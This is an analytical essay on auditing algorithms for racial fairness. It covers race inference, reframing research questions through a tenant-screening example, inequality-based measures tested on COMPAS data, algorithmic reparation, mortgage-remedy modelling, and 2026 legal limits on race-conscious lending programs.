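Researchers increasingly infer race. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez report that citations of the main papers on BISG more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. The practice is also spreading to insurance, where Xin and colleagues describe a draft testing framework in Colorado and guidance in New York under which race could be inferred when insurers lack data on it. The federal government has moved in the other direction, and the FTC now uses its objections to inferred race to argue against disparate-impact claims.

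The 2030 census will change the categories again by combining the separate questions about race and Hispanic ethnicity into one. Auditors who adopt the combined question will have to decide whether an applicant who ticks both "Black" and "Hispanic" counts toward the Black selection rate, the Hispanic rate or both.

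## Changing the research question and the remedy

An auditor with excellent data on race can still miss the harm by asking the wrong question. Some researchers therefore want to change a study's question or its purpose. They have tested few of these proposals, and mostly in simulations.

### Watson-Daniels's principles and procedure

Watson-Daniels gives researchers three principles. The first is to challenge habits that ignore racial context, which she thinks come more often from inattention than from considered belief. The second is to value what people of color report about their own lives. The third is to attend to present harms that have a history, even when colleagues dismiss that history as too old to matter.

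She warns against relying too much or too little on lived experience. A colleague of color isn't automatically an expert on racism, and many researchers of color trained only in computer science.

Watson-Daniels's procedure has three steps, which researchers repeat. They translate an idea about racism into a question about an algorithm, identify what the translation gained and what it left out, and then restore the lost connection. She expects this to be difficult. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, for example, has influenced sociologists, but it covers so many technologies that computer scientists struggle to turn its ideas into a particular study. Watson-Daniels also wants courses, internships and jobs for people trained in both subjects. She illustrates the procedure with the history of intersectionality but doesn't design a study with it.

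### A tenant-screening study

Suppose a company sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will face an eviction case. A tenants' group says that landlords keep refusing Black renters because of the score. A researcher turns this complaint into a familiar question, whether the model has equal error rates for Black and white tenants. She labels each tenant by whether a landlord filed to evict them within two years. The error rates are equal, and she could stop there and report that the model is fair.

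Instead, she asks what the translation left out. The renters had complained about losing homes, but she had measured errors. Her label also records a landlord's decision as if it were the tenant's conduct. One renter says her landlord files for eviction whenever the rent is a week late, then drops the case when she pays. The case still appears when she applies for another apartment, so an old practice continues to harm her. The researcher treats this as a lead, because one renter can't tell her how common the practice is. She asks a housing scholar which records would show how common it is, and looks up how the cases ended.

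| | Black tenants | White tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants in the study | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Landlord filed for eviction | 120 | 60 |
| Landlord dropped the case after the tenant paid | 50 | 10 |
| Landlord won in court | 70 | 50 |

Landlords filed against Black tenants twice as often, but won against them only 1.4 times as often. The researcher can ask whether landlords file sooner against Black tenants than against white tenants who owe the same rent, and whether the score passes that difference on to the next landlord. In her revised design, she obtains rent ledgers, compares tenants with equal debts, and retrains the model without the dropped cases. She then counts how many applicants would be denied a home under each version.

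The check could have left the ratio at two to one. If landlords had dropped a third of the cases in each group, they would have won 80 cases against Black tenants and 40 against white tenants.

On a second pass, she would notice that court victories also leave out, for example, tenants who withheld rent because the heating was broken. Watson-Daniels gives no rule for when to stop, but a reasonable one is to stop when nothing still missing could plausibly change the finding.

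### Studying the institution

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* recommends that researchers ask whether a racial comparison is necessary before they divide data by race. Hanna and her coauthors think serious problems are often visible without one. They report that in nine of the 13 jurisdictions in the "dirty data" study, the software took in records from periods when the police department was under investigation, which was reason for concern even without comparing forecasts by race.

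A researcher who took this approach to tenant screening would start with the landlords, calculating how quickly each one files for eviction after a missed payment and whether a few of them account for most of the dropped cases. If they do, the screening company could exclude those landlords' filings without using race. The researcher would still need data on tenants' race to find out whether this narrowed the racial gap. The police study did not measure the size of the effect either.

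*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) gives a philosophical reason to widen the inquiry. It contrasts formal equality, a "fair contest" that judges everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, with substantive equality, which also considers the social relationships and institutions around the decision. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people." That fits tenant screening, where a landlord may ignore the score or refuse everyone below an arbitrary number. It fits the health score less well, because Black patients' share of automatic places in the care program depended directly on what the model predicted.

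### Fairness measures that take merit as given

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe object to the goal assumed in fairness measures. Many of these measures test whether people of equal merit get equal treatment. Kasy and Abebe define merit as whatever the decision maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity. An employer that predicted productivity perfectly and hired only to maximize profit would then be fair by definition, whatever had made some applicants more productive than others.

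Their example of what this leaves out has four applicants. Two belong to a group whose members have one unit of income, and two belong to a group whose members have none. A job adds one unit. The government at first pays the employer to hire from the poorer group, then stops.

| Applicant | Income with the subsidy | Income without it |
|---|---|---|
| Better-off group, productive | 2 (hired) | 2 (hired) |
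| Better-off group, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Poorer group, productive | 1 (hired) | 1 (hired) |
| Poorer group, unproductive | 1 (hired) | 0 |
| Variance of income | 0.19 | 0.50 |

With the subsidy, everyone hired from the better-off group is productive, but only half of those hired from the poorer group are, so the employer fails the test of equal average merit. Ending the subsidy makes the hiring fair by that test but also makes incomes more unequal.

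The subsidy does better in this comparison because the employer hires three people with it and two without it, and nobody in the example pays for it. The conflict remains, however, if there are only two jobs. Hiring both people from the poorer group would leave all four applicants with one unit each, but it would also mean hiring an unproductive applicant over a productive one, which matters a lot if the job is nursing.

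Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell draw a related distinction in their work on European discrimination law. As Watson-Daniels describes it, "bias preserving" measures reproduce the status quo and "bias transforming" ones don't. She objects that the technical meaning of "bias transforming" is unclear.

Researchers can check whether a fairness criterion depends on the records being true by asking if a model that reproduced them perfectly would always satisfy it. In the tenant example, a perfect predictor of eviction filings would make no errors for either group, so it would satisfy equal error rates while marking 12 percent of Black tenants and 6 percent of white tenants as risky. It would fail to satisfy equal selection rates, a criterion that doesn't depend on the filings being true.

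Passing that second test would change little, though. If the company marked 9 percent of each group as risky, it would clear at least 30 Black tenants who had filings against them and mark at least 30 white tenants who had none. The landlords would keep filing as before. Watson-Daniels cites no test of whether choosing such a measure improves anyone's situation, and she notes that other scholars doubt existing measures can do so.

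### Measuring the effect on inequality

Kasy and Abebe propose that researchers estimate how an algorithm changes inequality. An auditor first chooses a population, a measure of inequality, and an outcome that matters to the people affected, such as income or days in jail. The auditor then estimates how much the decision changes the outcome for each kind of person, and multiplies this by how much the algorithm changes that person's chance of getting the decision.

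The choice of which population to study can matter as much as the algorithm. Suppose a town has 1,000 Black residents, 100 of whom apply for loans. A lender raises each applicant's chance of approval by 10 percentage points, and each loan eventually adds $20,000 to the borrower's wealth. The average gain is $2,000 among the applicants but $200 among all Black residents of the town.

They tried the approach on the COMPAS data by estimating how much a score above 4 adds to a defendant's time in jail. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical sets of scores. In the first, they lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point. In the second, the scores predicted rearrest perfectly.

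| Scores | Rearrested among high scorers (Black, white) | Average days in jail (Black, white) | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by race | 67%, 55% | 49.1, 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Actual | 64%, 60% | 53.0, 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 65.9, 42.9 | 23.0 |

The shifted scores are the least fair by the test of equal merit, but they have the smallest racial gap in jail time. Perfect prediction passes that test and leaves the racial gap almost unchanged, so Kasy and Abebe are slightly wrong to say that inequality between the groups rises at each step. Inequality among all defendants does rise sharply, with the range that contains the middle half of jail times growing from 25 days to 60.

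Shifting the scores narrows the gap in jail time between Black and white defendants, but about two thirds of that change comes from keeping white defendants in jail longer. Their average stay rises by 7.4 days, while that of Black defendants falls by 3.9, and the average for everyone rises slightly. An auditor who reported only the gap would call this progress, but one who also reported total days in jail might look for a remedy that released more Black defendants without detaining more white ones.

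Kasy and Abebe's estimates also depend on the assumption that, once they account for race, age, sex, criminal record and the charge, nothing else connects a defendant's score with jail time. They call this a strong assumption. A defendant's job or behavior in court could easily connect the two.

### Who chooses the goal

If inequality can be measured in different ways, someone has to choose the measure. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) considers the easiest case, in which the decision maker already wants to reduce inequality. A city housing office might have that goal, but a landlord's goal is usually to collect rent.

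Kasy and Abebe propose calculating how much weight a decision rule implicitly gives to each person's welfare. Suppose a place in a care program costs $10,000 and would improve a white patient's health by four units and a Black patient's by five. A hospital that admits only the white patient acts as if a unit of the white patient's health were worth more than $2,500 and a unit of the Black patient's less than $2,000. The calculation shows the priorities implicit in a system's decisions, but it doesn't reveal anyone's values, because the hospital may have believed that predicted cost was a good measure of need.

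Others want the people affected to help shape the research. Hanna and her coauthors borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that research on injustice should begin with the harms that oppressed groups identify, and they point to public health researchers who design studies with communities. Critical race theory treats racism as part of how ordinary institutions work. In a 2020 paper, Ihudiya Finda Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and three colleagues applied it to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Watson-Daniels cites their argument that storytelling by people of color can serve as a research method and make the field more inclusive.

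In the tenant study, the researcher would bring in renters before choosing the label and let them propose a different one. Neither Watson-Daniels nor Hanna and her coauthors compare a study designed this way with a conventional one. To make that comparison, researchers could give two teams the same records, assign renters to advise one team, and check both teams' findings against court files neither had seen.

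It also matters who participates. Renters who have fought an eviction are more likely to come to a meeting than people who never got a lease, and a small landlord who can't pay the mortgage has a stake too. Renters are well placed to say which harms matter most to them, but researchers still have to get the number of dropped eviction cases from the court.

### Algorithmic reparation

In *Algorithmic reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) want to replace fairness with redress as the goal. Drawing on theories of intersectionality, they call for algorithms that "name, unmask, and undo" harms, both in who gets what and how systems portray people. They also propose abolishing some systems. The underlying argument, as *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) summarizes it, is that in an unjust society a fair algorithm only obscures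 the injustice behind unequal outcomes.

The aim is vague. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, notes that philosophers disagree about what reparations are. For the tenant-screening company, reparations could mean paying applicants it had wrongly marked as risky, deleting every dropped case, or closing down. A study that supported one of these remedies might not be evidence for or against the others.

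Recent work has explored the idea more than tested it. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) maps possible reparative actions using theories of justice. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) examines datasets that the civic technology group Tattle made in response to harms. It discusses what such work might repair, without aiming for a yes-or-no answer to the question in its title. *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) is too sweeping in judging efforts toward fairness unsuccessful so far. The new label for the health score removed most of the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score, and its designers did not need a theory of reparations.

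### Pricing a housing remedy

The most concrete application concerns mortgages. *Beyond Fairness* (Lohia and colleagues, 2022) uses a model to estimate the cost of a policy that would get loans for Black applicants who would otherwise be refused, rather than to assess borrowers.

The researchers trained a model on American mortgage applications from 2020 to predict who gets a prime loan, one with an interest rate close to the standard rate. Race was not an input. They then looked for the smallest change in each rejected Black applicant's debt or down payment that would reverse the prediction. For example, someone who wants to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 house has a loan-to-value ratio of 85 percent. If the model would accept 80 percent, the remedy is a down payment $5,000 larger.

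Among applicants for conventional loans, the model rejected 41,830 Black borrowers, and this kind of help would have reversed 39,028 of those decisions. The down payments came to $891 million, an average of $41,256 for each person who needed one. Others needed an average of $205 a month toward their debts.

Evanston, Illinois, offered $25,000 for housing to Black residents who had lived there between 1919 and 1968, or whose ancestors had. When So and colleagues used the model to assess this program, they found that the money would have reversed only 500 of 1,843 refusals (27 percent) for conventional loans in the surrounding county if borrowers had put it toward a down payment. The same sum would have reversed 1,513 of 2,266 refusals (67 percent) for federally insured loans if borrowers had spent it on two years of debt payments.

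These are predictions about a model of lenders. The data contained no credit scores, which real lenders rely on heavily, and the county's applicants weren't necessarily eligible for Evanston's grants. The study also models only loan approval, so it can't show whether borrowers could keep up with their payments, especially after two years of help with their debts ended.

So and colleagues openly favor reparations, but their advocacy doesn't seem to have shaped the Evanston figures, which show a program they sympathize with falling short for most conventional borrowers. Their recommendation of larger grants depends more on their goal, and a skeptic might conclude instead that the money would do more good elsewhere.

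The risk is greater in their historical study of redlining. They compared neighborhoods that federal appraisers had graded "hazardous" in the 1930s with better-graded ones nearby. In the 1940s, the return on a home over ten years was 16 to 20 percentage points lower in the hazardous areas, a gap they attribute to discrimination. After the Fair Housing Act of 1968, the gap closed and for a time reversed. They attribute the higher returns to gentrification and to conditions that attracted predatory lenders. Their explanations for the low and high returns may both be right, but together they let the researchers count any return as evidence of exploitation. The researchers could have stated in advance what evidence would count against each explanation. For example, predatory lending would be a poor explanation if most buyers in the years of higher returns had ordinary mortgages.

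### Legal limits on race-conscious remedies

American lenders may run special purpose credit programs, which extend credit to groups that have had trouble getting it. *Race-neutral vs race-conscious* models a national version and estimates that programs for Black borrowers would be two to three times as effective as the existing kinds at closing the racial gap in housing wealth.

Most lenders can no longer offer them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April 2026 rule, which also rejected disparate-impact claims in lending, bars creditors from using race to define who qualifies (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The ban applies to for-profit companies (American Banker, *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*). It took effect on July 21, and the first plaintiffs to sue didn't ask the court to suspend it while their case is pending (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Their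 case will not be fully briefed until January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed a second suit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

A lender could instead offer better terms to anyone from a neighborhood that banks once refused to serve. If 40 percent of the people who qualified were Black, a $10 million program would deliver $4 million to Black borrowers, compared with the full $10 million if the lender selected borrowers by race. Even this approach might be legally risky, because the Justice Department has objected to neutral employment rules meant to change the racial balance and could extend that objection to lending.
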